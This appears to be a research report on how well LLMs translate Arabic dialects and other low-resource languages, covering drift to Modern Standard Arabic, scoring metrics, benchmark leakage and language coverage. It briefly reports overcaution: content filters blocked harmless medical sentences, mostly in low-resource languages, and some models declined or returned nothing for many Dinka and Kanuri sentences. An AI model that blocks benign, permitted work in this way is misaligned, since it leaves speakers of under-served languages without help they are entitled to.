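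Arabizi may benefit even less from MSA because the two use different scripts. *Interference Matrix* (2025) studied 83 languages and found that patterns of interference followed script more closely than language family, and that low-resource languages were more vulnerable. The study used models that analyse text, and Arabizi wasn't its subject, but its findings suggest that English and French could interfere more with Arabizi than with dialect in Arabic script.

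### Why models answer in the standard language

When a user asks for a translation into "Arabic", the model has to choose a variety, which it does indirectly, token by token. Suppose it is translating "very beautiful" and has already written جميل ("beautiful"), which works in both MSA and Egyptian. The next word has to mean "very". The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

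| Next word | Variety | User asked for "Arabic" | User asked for "Egyptian Arabic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| جدا | MSA | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| أوي | Egyptian | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| اوي | Egyptian, another spelling | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| قوي | Egyptian, another spelling | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Other words | Mostly other dialects | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes the MSA word in both cases. With "Arabic", it does so because MSA is the most common written form. With "Egyptian Arabic", the three Egyptian spellings have a combined probability of 0.58, but each is less probable than the single MSA spelling. The model can therefore choose MSA over a dialect partly because the dialect has no standard spelling.

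Many programs instead choose randomly according to the probabilities, which would produce an Egyptian spelling 58% of the time here. Even then, one MSA word makes MSA words more likely in the rest of the sentence.

A model that drifts to the standard variety may still be able to write the dialect. Robinson and colleagues found that models understood dialects better than they produced them, but wrote no less fluently when they did use dialect. Giving one model five examples of dialect answers made it use the requested dialect more often. This fits the probability explanation, since the examples make dialect words more likely to follow.

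Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, may add to the drift. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the example answers used at this stage are mostly in formal MSA. When they compared models before and after post-training, two models from Cohere kept to the user's dialect better before it. Llama 3.1 was among the best both before and after, so post-training doesn't have to make a model much worse at keeping to the dialect.

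Another possible explanation is that models convert dialects into MSA internally. Boisnard argues that the internal representations of Maghrebi Arabic tend to converge on those of MSA. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this idea in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, using five fairly small models and the same travel sentences in MSA and the dialects of 25 cities. At each layer, or processing stage, they measured how strongly each variety attracted the representations of words from the others. All the scores, including MSA's, stayed close to 1/26, or about 0.04, the value expected if no variety dominated.

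The dialects overlapped heavily with each other and with MSA, which may be harmful even if MSA isn't dominant. Sallouh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elshabrawy and colleagues in which separating dialect representations from those of MSA improved dialect writing. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) found that the parts of a model most closely associated with dialect were mostly in its late layers, near the point where it chooses its output. Both results are compatible with drift that arises mainly when the model writes.

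Sallouh and colleagues list MSA's larger share of the training data, its standard spelling and post-training as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate them. To test the effect of spelling, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on the same dialect text, one with the original spellings and the other with a single spelling for each word. If the second model drifted less, inconsistent spelling would be part of the cause.

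## Translation quality across Arabic dialects

LLMs usually preserve most of the meaning when they translate between English and an Arabic dialect, but when asked to write in a dialect, they often produce Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or a mixture of MSA and dialect. Their scores are lowest for Maghrebi dialects. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, which both rely mainly on scores such as BLEU that are less reliable for dialects than for standard languages.

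### The Alexandria test

*Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) contains about 107,000 turns of dialogue, each in English and in a dialect from one of 13 Arab countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the English dialogues, on subjects such as health, farming and legal matters. People from each country translated them, and a second person from the same country reviewed every translation. The reviewers left 68% of the turns unchanged and reported serious problems in 1%. The collection has since led to a translation competition, *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026).

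The translators wrote in Arabic script and chose their own spellings. They could keep common English or French words in Latin letters, as a Moroccan translator did with *mot de passe* ("password"). The collection therefore covers code-switching but not Arabizi.

El Mekki and colleagues tested 24 LLMs in both directions on about 1,100 turns per country. They gave each model the earlier turns of the dialogue and told it who was speaking to whom. Google's Gemini models did best. Egyptian and Levantine dialects generally had the highest spBLEU scores and Maghrebi dialects the lowest, with Mauritanian last. The newest models tested were from the Gemini 3 family, so the results predate the leading models of late 2026.

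Models scored higher translating every dialect into English than translating English into that dialect. Scores in different target languages aren't directly comparable, but Robinson and colleagues also found that models understand dialects better than they write them, so the difference is probably real.

LLMs were clearly better than the older NLLB, which supports nine of the 13 dialects. Three LLMs given only the sentence and the name of the dialect scored higher than NLLB on all nine. For Tunisian, NLLB scored 10.64, while Command A, an open-weight model from Cohere, scored 23.91.

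Context about the conversation didn't reliably improve translations. When El Mekki and colleagues gave Cohere's Aya Expanse the subject and the speakers' roles and genders, its Tunisian score fell from 15.97 to 8.34. Most models also translated worse when they reasoned before answering, although reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score for translating into dialect by 2 points.

### Human ratings and differences between cities

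Native speakers rated translations from English by six of the models. They scored adequacy from 1 to 5 and, on a second scale, how much the text sounded like a native speaker of the dialect. On the second scale, 5 means fully authentic, 3 means a mixture of dialect and MSA, and 2 means correct MSA. An accurate translation into MSA could therefore get 5 for adequacy and 2 for dialect.

The table shows the results for Command A. The last column measures how much vocabulary the human dialect translations share with NLLB's MSA versions of the same sentences.

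| Dialect | spBLEU | Adequacy | Dialect and fluency | Overlap with MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 29.45 | 3.72 | 3.31 | 0.17 |
| Saudi | 29.40 | 4.93 | 4.36 | 0.23 |
| Syrian | 26.96 | 4.08 | 3.80 | 0.22 |
| Jordanian | 25.41 | 4.98 | 3.95 | 0.21 |
| Palestinian | 25.29 | 4.62 | 4.12 | 0.19 |
| Lebanese | 21.13 | 4.44 | 4.14 | 0.15 |
| Tunisian | 20.79 | 2.94 | 2.85 | 0.14 |
| Yemeni | 20.51 | 4.47 | 3.66 | 0.19 |
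| Moroccan | 20.01 | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.10 |

Human ratings put the dialects in a different order from spBLEU. Egyptian had the highest spBLEU score but the second-lowest adequacy, while Yemeni and Moroccan had low spBLEU scores and fairly high adequacy. Among all 13 countries, Tunisian came last for adequacy with four of the six models, and Mauritanian came last for dialect with all six.

Differences in how strictly raters scored could explain part of this. Egypt, Jordan, Sudan, Tunisia and Yemen had only one rater each, and the Jordanian rater gave five of the six models a perfect average adequacy score of 5.00. Licht and colleagues' method of having all raters score a common set of sentences would have helped correct for such differences, but El Mekki and colleagues do not report doing this. Where two people rated the same translations, their agreement was only fair to moderate.

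Comparisons within a country are more reliable because the same people gave both ratings. Models nearly always scored higher for adequacy than for dialect, sometimes by a wide margin. Aya Expanse scored 4.60 for adequacy in Yemeni but only 2.25 for dialect. In Mauritanian, it had the highest adequacy score of the six models (3.64) and the lowest dialect score (2.04). It may have preserved more of the meaning because it wrote in MSA, which it generated better.

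Arabic also marks the gender of the person addressed, which the English "you" doesn't. When El Mekki and colleagues specified the speakers' genders, models usually chose the right forms in over 90% of translations. Jon and colleagues didn't specify gender, and most of the models they examined by hand used masculine forms when the English was ambiguous.

Translation quality can also differ within a country. El Mekki and colleagues compared the three best models on local varieties and found consistent gaps, for example between urban and rural Palestinian. Mostly the same varieties were harder for all three models. But translators from different places worked on different dialogues, so harder sentences or one translator's habits could also have lowered every model's score for a variety.

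The collection also covers local varieties unevenly, with ten for Palestinian Arabic and five for Omani, but only Cairene for Egypt and a single general variety for Morocco. The high Egyptian score may therefore not apply to people from southern Egypt.

### Does similarity to MSA explain the gaps?

El Mekki and colleagues suggest that models do better on dialects that resemble Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Moroccan, which has a word overlap of 0.10 with MSA, scored far lower than Saudi, which has an overlap of 0.23. Within each country, sentences that shared more words with MSA also tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.19 for Syrian to 0.48 for Saudi.

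Across the nine dialects in the table, the correlation between overlap and spBLEU is substantial, at about 0.7. But Yemeni has the same overlap as Palestinian and scores almost 5 points lower, while Egyptian has less overlap than either and scores the highest of the nine. Models have probably seen more Egyptian text than Yemeni text, which would explain both exceptions, but El Mekki and colleagues didn't measure this.

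Vocabulary shared with MSA also contributes to the correlation. If a model writes MSA when asked for Saudi, some of its words will still match the Saudi reference. The same mistake scores lower in Moroccan, which shares less vocabulary with MSA. El Mekki and colleagues conclude that translations are better when a dialect is close to MSA, but their scores can't distinguish better translations from MSA that happens to match the reference.

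### Does code-switching explain them?

The second explanation is code-switching. El Mekki and colleagues compared Command A's scores on turns whose human translations contained Latin letters with its scores on the rest. Command A scored 4.5 to 6.2 points lower on the turns with Latin letters in Egyptian, Jordanian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Palestinian and Tunisian, but 1.0 to 3.4 points higher on them in Saudi, Syrian and Yemeni. Code-switching was rare in those last three dialects, so the higher averages may come from only a few sentences.

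Code-switching could explain much of the Tunisian gap. Without Latin letters, Tunisian turns scored 24.41, slightly more than Jordanian ones at 24.17. It can't explain the Moroccan gap, because Moroccan turns without Latin letters scored 20.81, compared with 27.86 for Egyptian.

Part of the drop probably comes from the instructions. The prompt required Arabic script, but the human translators could use Latin letters for foreign words. If the reference contains *mot de passe*, a model that follows the prompt can't match those words, even if it uses a good Arabic equivalent. Translators used foreign words mainly for technical terms, and technical sentences may also be harder to translate for other reasons.

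This comparison tested only translation from English, so it doesn't show how well the models would understand a Tunisian message that includes French.

### What changes when the prompt names a dialect

Jon and colleagues measured how often models drift to MSA, using the MADAR test sets. MADAR consists mainly of travel sentences, and its translators put the same 2,000 sentences into the dialects of 25 cities. This makes its dialects easier to compare than Alexandria's, where each country has its own English dialogues. But MADAR's sentences average about six words, compared with 13 in Alexandria, and cover a much narrower range of subjects.

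The researchers asked LLMs to translate English sentences into "Arabic" and then into a named variety, such as "Egyptian Arabic". The table shows the BLEU scores of GPT-4.1-mini, one of the two best models.

| Reference translations | Prompt asked for "Arabic" | Prompt named the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Palestinian | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Saudi | 9.5 | 16.1 |
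| Lebanese | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Algerian | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 |

When the prompt asked only for "Arabic", the model mostly wrote MSA, so both the Egyptian and Moroccan scores were low. Naming the dialect roughly quadrupled the Egyptian score and more than tripled the Moroccan one, which shows that the model could write much more dialect than it did by default. It also widened the gap between the two scores from 2.8 points to 13.0, revealing how much better the model could write Egyptian than Moroccan.

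Omani was the only dialect whose score fell. The Omani references are apparently close to MSA, since the output for "Arabic" matched them better than it matched the MSA references. When the target was Omani, the model may have added dialect words that the translators hadn't used. The lower score doesn't mean that Omanis would prefer the "Arabic" output.

Some models did not follow the instruction. Jon and colleagues had people rate 100 Egyptian Arabic translations from each of four models for accuracy and for use of the dialect, on a scale from 0 to 100.

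| Model | Accuracy | Dialect | Errors found | Errors involving the wrong variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 (70B) | 94.6 | 98.5 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 28 | 7 |
| Command R | 93.4 | 86.8 | 69 | 37 |
| EuroLLM | 93.0 | 36.4 | 94 | 69 |

EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, was almost as accurate as the others but translated mostly into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). An Egyptian who reads MSA well could use its translations to understand a notice, but would sound oddly formal sending them to a friend. Nile-Chat translated into Egyptian or Sudanese Arabic regardless of which dialect the prompt named, because its developers had built it for those two.

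The best models still made mistakes with meaning. GPT-4.1-mini translated 11 phrases too literally. One translation rendered "around" in "around here" with a word meaning "approximately". Egyptian is one of the best-supported dialects, so these high accuracy ratings may not apply to Moroccan or Algerian, which nobody rated in this study.

### How a valid spelling loses points

BLEU counts exact matches, so it penalises a correct dialect translation whose spelling differs from the reference. For example, Egyptians can write "very" as أوي or قوي, and "this" as ده or دا.

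| Translation | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, identical to the reference | الأكل في المطعم ده حلو أوي | 100 |
| Egyptian, different spelling of "very" | الأكل في المطعم ده حلو قوي | 76 |
| Egyptian, different spellings of "very" and "this" | الأكل في المطعم دا حلو قوي | 0 |
| MSA | الطعام في هذا المطعم جيد جدا | 0 |

In the second row, five of the six words match, as do four of the five two-word sequences, three of the four three-word sequences and two of the three four-word sequences. The translation has the same length as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is

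$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76.$$

One different spelling therefore lowers the score by 24 points. With two, no four-word sequence matches, so the product is zero, and the good Egyptian sentence gets the same score as the MSA one. Researchers normally combine the counts for a whole test set, so a single sentence rarely produces a zero, but different spellings still reduce the number of matches.

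Jon and colleagues reduced the problem by treating some interchangeable letters as identical before scoring. That would make أوي and اوي count as the same word, but not أوي and قوي. The character-based metric chrF penalizes such differences less.

These losses make low BLEU scores hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored 23.6 on Egyptian, although human raters gave it 96.3 out of 100 for accuracy on their sample. Even a system that scores under 10 can produce usable translations. EuroLLM scored 7.0 across all the MADAR test sets, but the Egyptian sample suggests that much of its output was accurate MSA.

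Spelling also affects comparisons between dialects. If Moroccans vary their spelling more than Egyptians, equally good translations will score lower in Moroccan. Neither study measured how much of the gap between dialects comes from spelling variation.

Reference translations can favour MSA too. In *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026), NLLB and another older system got higher BLEU scores than a model trained to write specific dialects, largely because the older systems wrote MSA and the references contained a lot of it. El Mekki and colleagues mention a similar problem with FLORES+, a widely used test set whose "Moroccan" sentences are reportedly almost all MSA. On such a test, a developer could raise a model's score by making it write less dialect.

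Alexandria may have a milder form of this problem. Of 28 translators who answered a survey, 24 had used AI or another translation tool, most often Google Translate. They used it mainly to look up terms and understand the English, but some had a tool write an MSA draft and then changed it into dialect. Reviewers rated the finished translations 9.03 out of 10 for authenticity, so the translators had probably removed most of the MSA, but any that remained would favour models that drift into MSA.

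### Why COMET preferred MSA

COMET doesn't depend on exact matches, so it could in theory solve the spelling problem, but it scored MSA output higher than correct dialect output. One cause, according to Jon and colleagues, is that COMET is designed to take the texts as input without their intended languages. When the user wanted Egyptian, it therefore can't detect that an accurate MSA translation is in the wrong variety.

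The other likely cause is training data. If COMET was trained on little Egyptian Arabic, it may represent an Egyptian sentence poorly and underestimate how close the sentence is to the English. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) gives this as the probable reason COMET and a similar metric, BERTScore, did badly on dialects in preliminary experiments.

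Giving COMET a reference translation in dialect helped only partly, and it still scored MSA translations higher. El Mekki and colleagues therefore left COMET out. On the Egyptian sample, BLEU and chrF agreed with the human ratings better than COMET did, but that comparison covered only four models.

### What human raters can add

Human raters can judge meaning and dialect separately, and can also identify the kinds of mistake a system makes. *Ara-HOPE* (Alabdullah, Han and Lin, 2026) presents a rating scheme for translation from dialect into MSA. Raters answer yes-or-no questions that lead them to one of five types of error: grammar, names, dialect terms, other changes of meaning, and unnatural style. They consider style only if the translation preserves the meaning. They then score each error as minor or major.

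Two Syrians with degrees in Arabic used the scheme on 200 Levantine tweets translated by three older systems.

| System | No errors | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Jais | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| NLLB | 19% | 19% | 62% |

Most of the errors were mistranslated dialect terms or other changes of meaning, and grammatical errors were rare. NLLB, for example, translated a Syrian word for "amazing" literally, describing the weather as "crazy". A fluent mistake like this is hard to notice for a reader who doesn't know the dialect. These systems are several years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the types of error are still useful for testing newer models.

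The two raters agreed moderately well on the total severity of errors in each tweet, scoring 0.50 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on style was only 0.12 to 0.28. Human ratings are therefore better evidence of whether a translation preserves the meaning than of whether it sounds natural.

*LQM* (2026) sorts errors in translation between dialects and English into finer categories. It has separate categories for using the wrong variety or level of formality, mishandling proverbs and forms of address, and misunderstanding words. An older scheme often put all of these under "mistranslation", which made it difficult to tell whether a model had misunderstood the dialect or just written MSA.

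### Test sentences in the training data

A model may have been trained on the test sentences and their translations. MADAR has been public since 2018, and the developers of many LLMs don't disclose their training data. Jon and colleagues therefore warn that high scores on it may overstate how well a model translates. A model that has memorised a translation can reproduce even the translator's spelling, which BLEU rewards. Human ratings don't solve this problem, since a memorised translation is also accurate and in the right dialect.

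Leakage could also distort comparisons. Jais 2 scored 25.4 across all the MADAR test sets, compared with 15.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. Jais 2 was trained much more on dialects, which may explain the difference, but its training data could also have included more of MADAR. Low scores are easier to trust because leakage would have raised them.

Alexandria's dialogues are newer, and El Mekki and colleagues keep part of the collection private for future tests. The published results use the public part, which later models may train on. The results may also be biased towards Gemini models, which translated the English text best. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that text, so related models may find it easier to translate, or they may be better translators.

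### A study that found almost no gap

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the gaps have closed. The researchers tested translation between MSA and 13 dialects using 3,471 dialogues about everyday life. GPT-5 rated the translations from 1 to 5. Its average overall ratings for its own translations into MSA ranged only from 4.71 for Tunisian and Yemeni to 4.89 for Jordanian.

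The ratings were lower and less equal when GPT-5 translated from MSA into the dialects:

| Dialect | Into MSA, GPT-5's rating | Into MSA, BLEU | Into dialect, GPT-5's rating | Into dialect, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 4.76 | 35.3 | 4.81 | 23.9 |
| Egyptian | 4.78 | 34.7 | 4.74 | 36.6 |
| Jordanian | 4.89 | 54.5 | 4.67 | 23.3 |
| Tunisian | 4.71 | 32.7 | 4.50 | 15.8 |
| Moroccan | 4.79 | 49.0 | 4.44 | 26.9 |
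| Yemeni | 4.71 | 39.4 | 3.96 | 20.9 |

The wide range of BLEU scores for translation into MSA doesn't refute the judge. MSA has a standard spelling, so spelling can't explain much of the range, but the way the researchers made the dataset might. An LLM drafted the dialogues in MSA, and native speakers revised them before translating them into dialect. If Jordanian translators stayed closer to the MSA than Tunisian ones did, a model translating back into MSA would match the original more easily from Jordanian, even if it understood both dialects equally well.

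More seriously, GPT-5 was judging its own work. It gave its own dialect translations an average of 4.53 and those by native speakers 3.86. For MSA, the averages were 4.77 and 4.18. GPT-5 may have translated better, but its scores may also be biased towards its own style. The researchers had told the human translators to avoid literal translation, and a judge strict about meaning could have penalised them for following that instruction.

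Al Kautsar and colleagues compared some of the judge's ratings with human ratings in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati. For the adequacy of GPT-5's own translations, the average difference was at most 0.4 points. For translations by Qwen 3, a much weaker model, it was between 0.92 and 1.80 points. They didn't check the judge's ratings for use of the right dialect, the measure that varied most between models.

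An automatic measure called ALDi provides independent evidence that GPT-5 doesn't drift much towards MSA. It scores text from 0 for MSA to 1 for strongly dialectal. GPT-5's dialect translations averaged 0.61, the same as the human translations, while those of Hala, a small model built for Arabic, averaged 0.06. But ALDi doesn't measure whether a translation is in the right dialect.

A separate task suggests that GPT-5 might sometimes use a neighbouring dialect. When GPT-5 was asked to continue Algerian dialogues, GlotLID labelled only 4.5% of its replies as Algerian. Across all the North African countries, GlotLID labelled 93% of the replies as some North African dialect. GlotLID is unreliable at telling these dialects apart, so the figures don't prove that GPT-5 can't write Algerian, but they are a reason to ask Algerians to judge its replies.

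The study does make it likely that GPT-5 can understand clearly written dialogues in all 13 dialects well enough to restate them in MSA. It provides little evidence about translation into English, which the researchers didn't test, or about informal messages, since the dialogues were edited and written in Arabic script. The results also don't extend to smaller models. GPT-5 rated ALLaM, a model with 7 billion parameters built for Arabic, at 4.17 for its use of the right dialect in Egyptian but only 2.06 in Moroccan.

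## Translation quality in other dialects and low-resource languages

As with Arabic, systems usually translate other dialects and low-resource languages into English better than from English, and do worst on varieties with little text. But quality varies widely between languages. On a 2026 test of pandemic-related sentences, Google Translate did about as well from Nepali into English as from Spanish, while no system produced usable English from Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

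### Scores in 2026

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) ran that test on Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five LLMs. They used TICO-19, a set of sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and medical papers, with 2,100 test sentences in English and each of 36 other languages. The table gives some of the chrF++ scores.

| Language | Microsoft, from English | Google, from English | GPT-5.4, from English | Microsoft, into English | Google, into English | GPT-5.4, into English |
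|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.9 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Indonesian | 74.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Nepali | 53.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Bengali | 51.4 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Swahili | 60.0 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Amharic | 35.8 | 35.8 | 31.5 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Lingala | 65.6 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 52.2 | 47.9 | 39.1 |

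Scores for translation into English are comparable across languages because the researchers compared every translation with the same English sentences. Google's score for Nepali is only 0.3 points below its score for Spanish, but its scores for Amharic and Lingala are 14 and 27 points below. Scores for translation from English aren't directly comparable across languages, but they can be used to rank systems within a language. Google scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.4 into Nepali and 4 points higher into Amharic, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher into Spanish.

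Microsoft's score for translation into Lingala is oddly high, almost 20 points above the next best system's and higher than Microsoft's own score in the opposite direction. Microsoft may have better Lingala data, or its training text may include some of the test. Bansal and colleagues suspect that such leakage explains some very high scores for larger languages.

To save time and money, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning. They also chose light models from the other companies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results therefore apply more to fast, cheap models than to the strongest ones available in late 2026.

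*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) used a stronger Gemini model and included languages of the Americas. Models translated 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it scored at least 80, so a single critical error failed it. The table shows the percentage that passed.

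| Chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (397B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

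Gemini translates the large languages of South and Southeast Asia about as well as the European ones. It does much worse on the South American chain, probably because of Quechua and Guarani, since Portuguese and Spanish are well supported.

These percentages understate the quality of a single translation, because each chain has five steps and errors accumulate. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, a pass rate of 40% would mean that each step succeeded about 83% of the time ($0.83^5 \approx 0.4$). An advantage of the design is that the judge doesn't need to know Guarani, because it reads only English.

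Informal writing was the hardest category. Across all models and chains, 30.8% of texts with slang and colloquial language passed, compared with 61.5% of texts that tested basic meaning. Gemini did much better, passing 80.3% of the informal texts, but this was its lowest score in any category.

### Supported languages and usable languages

Language coverage has grown quickly. When researchers created TICO-19 in 2020, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system, and now almost all of them do. In 2022, Meta's NLLB covered 200 languages and, according to *PaliBench* (2026), improved BLEU scores by 44% over earlier systems.

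Bansal and colleagues measured support separately from quality. They counted a translation as usable if the system's output in that language scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and as borderline if it met only one of these thresholds. All nine major international and regional languages in the set, such as Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, had a usable system in both directions.

The results were much worse for about 20 languages that Translators without Borders, an aid organisation, had chosen as priorities. Gemini's translations into English were usable for 13 of them, Google's and Microsoft's for 12 each, and Claude's for six. Only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English. Among the African languages in the test, only Arabic, Swahili and Lingala had usable translations in both directions, and the Lingala result depends on Microsoft's unusual score.

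A language can count as supported even when a model translates it poorly. Dinka counts as supported by GPT-5.4-mini because the model produced output in both directions, but its score into English was only 27.2, even after the researchers excluded blocked sentences. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, citing insufficient knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences to be translated into Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region.

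OpenAI's content filters also blocked harmless medical sentences, mostly in low-resource languages. They blocked 27% of GPT-5.4's output when it translated from Lingala. Excluding the blocked sentences raises the model's score from 39.1 to 50.7, so the filters explain much of its apparent weakness in Lingala.

A language can also lose usable support after gaining it. Google's score for translating Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. The researchers don't know what Google changed.

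The usability thresholds are approximate. To check them, four people rated sample translations into English from four languages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant usable in a crisis. A rating of 3 corresponded to a chrF++ score of about 45, as the researchers had assumed, but to a BLEU score of only 23.5. The BLEU threshold may therefore be too strict. This matters for translation from English into Bengali and Hausa, which is borderline only because of its BLEU scores. Nobody rated translations from English, so the thresholds are least certain in that direction.

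Meta's newest system, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), is a family of models that covers 1,600 languages, far more than any of these products. The researchers estimated quality on a scale from 1 to 5, where a score above 2.5 roughly means that a system conveys the core meaning of most sentences. For translation into English, their main model passed that mark in 440 of 1,560 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB. But both models reached 3.5, which the researchers call good, in about 130 languages.

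Even 440 may be too high for everyday text, because the test consists of Bible verses and the models had trained on other parts of the Bible. The researchers also predicted the human scores from MetricX, an automatic measure. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from Cohere, reports that MetricX no longer agrees well with human ratings.

Human raters scored translations for 57 combinations of source and target language. Meta's model averaged 3.38 and the strongest competing system 2.67. The gap was largest for translations from well-resourced into low-resource languages, where Meta's model averaged 2.99 and the competing system 1.61. Both systems still mostly received the lowest possible score for translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

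Products often leave dialects off their lists of supported languages. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) notes that German dialects without their own international language code have no official support, and that developers don't evaluate their models on them. Several models answered "yes" when one of the authors asked in South Tyrolean dialect whether they understood her, but understanding one short question is weak evidence of how well they would translate a conversation.

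### Persian, Kurdish and Bengali dialects

A convenient way to compare dialect gaps comes from *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), which expresses the loss as a share of the score for the standard variety:

$$G = \frac{S_{\text{standard}} - S_{\text{dialect}}}{S_{\text{standard}}}.$$

TICO-19 contains the same sentences in Farsi (the Persian of Iran) and Dari (the Persian of Afghanistan). Microsoft scored 64.6 translating from Farsi into English and 63.1 from Dari, a gap of about 2%. Its Dari score was up from 57.4 in 2023. Dari is a favourable case because it is an official language with its own schools and publishers. Google's API could translate from Dari but not into it.

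The two main varieties of Kurdish are Kurmanji, usually written in Latin letters, and Sorani, usually written in a form of Arabic script. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji, both models wrote Sorani throughout. This error resembles the drift from Egyptian to MSA but is more serious, because Egyptians learn to read MSA at school, while someone who reads only Kurmanji may be unable to read Sorani at all. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji correctly, so a larger model isn't always better at choosing the right variety.

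*A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques for Bengali Standard-to-Dialect Machine Translation* (2025) tested translation from standard Bengali into the dialects of Chittagong and Habiganj, in Bangladesh. The researchers gave the models relevant pairs of standard and dialect sentences as examples. The table shows chrF scores for four of the models.

| Model | Chittagong | Habiganj |
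|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 72.5 | 62.1 |

Most models did better in Habiganj, but the larger Gemma was an exception. Its BLEU score in Chittagong was 57.1, twice that of the next best model, while the smaller Gemma scored only 20.2. Without an explanation for such a large difference within one model family, the result is weak evidence that LLMs can write Chittagong dialect well.

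The Chittagong dialect is probably hard to translate because it differs so much from standard Bengali. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) compares five dialects and describes Chittagong as the most distant, and only partly understood by speakers of standard Bengali. Without fine-tuning, models did best on Rangpur, the closest dialect. Sylhet has many words with no recognisable standard equivalent, and models often mistranslated its sentences completely even after fine-tuning.

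As in Arabic, some of the advantage of dialects close to the standard may come from the scoring, which rewards words they share with it.

### What predicts the gap

The amount of translated text available for a language is one of the clearest predictors of translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues grouped languages by how many sentence pairs, or in some cases longer translated passages, they had found for each. The table gives chrF++ scores for their main model and NLLB on BOUQuET, a test set from Meta.

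| Translated pairs available | New model, into English | NLLB, into English | New model, from English | NLLB, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| 1 to 50 million | 53.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 |

Scores fall at every step in both directions. The new model's largest gains over NLLB were for languages with 40,000 to 1 million sentence pairs. A Bible translation plus one other source is enough to reach the bottom of that range. Below 1,000 pairs, the new model did no better than NLLB.

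Unpaired text shows a similar pattern. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared GPT-4o's performance in 14 African languages with each language's share of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. GPT-4o performed best in Swahili, followed by Zulu and Hausa, and Wolof was among its weakest languages.

Scarce data reduces translation quality more in small models than in large ones. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) gives MetricX error scores for translation from English. Moving from the largest model to the smallest raised the error from 1.19 to 1.93 for German and from 4.61 to 11.03 for Estonian. A program that runs on a phone may therefore be much worse in a smaller language than a test of the largest model suggests.

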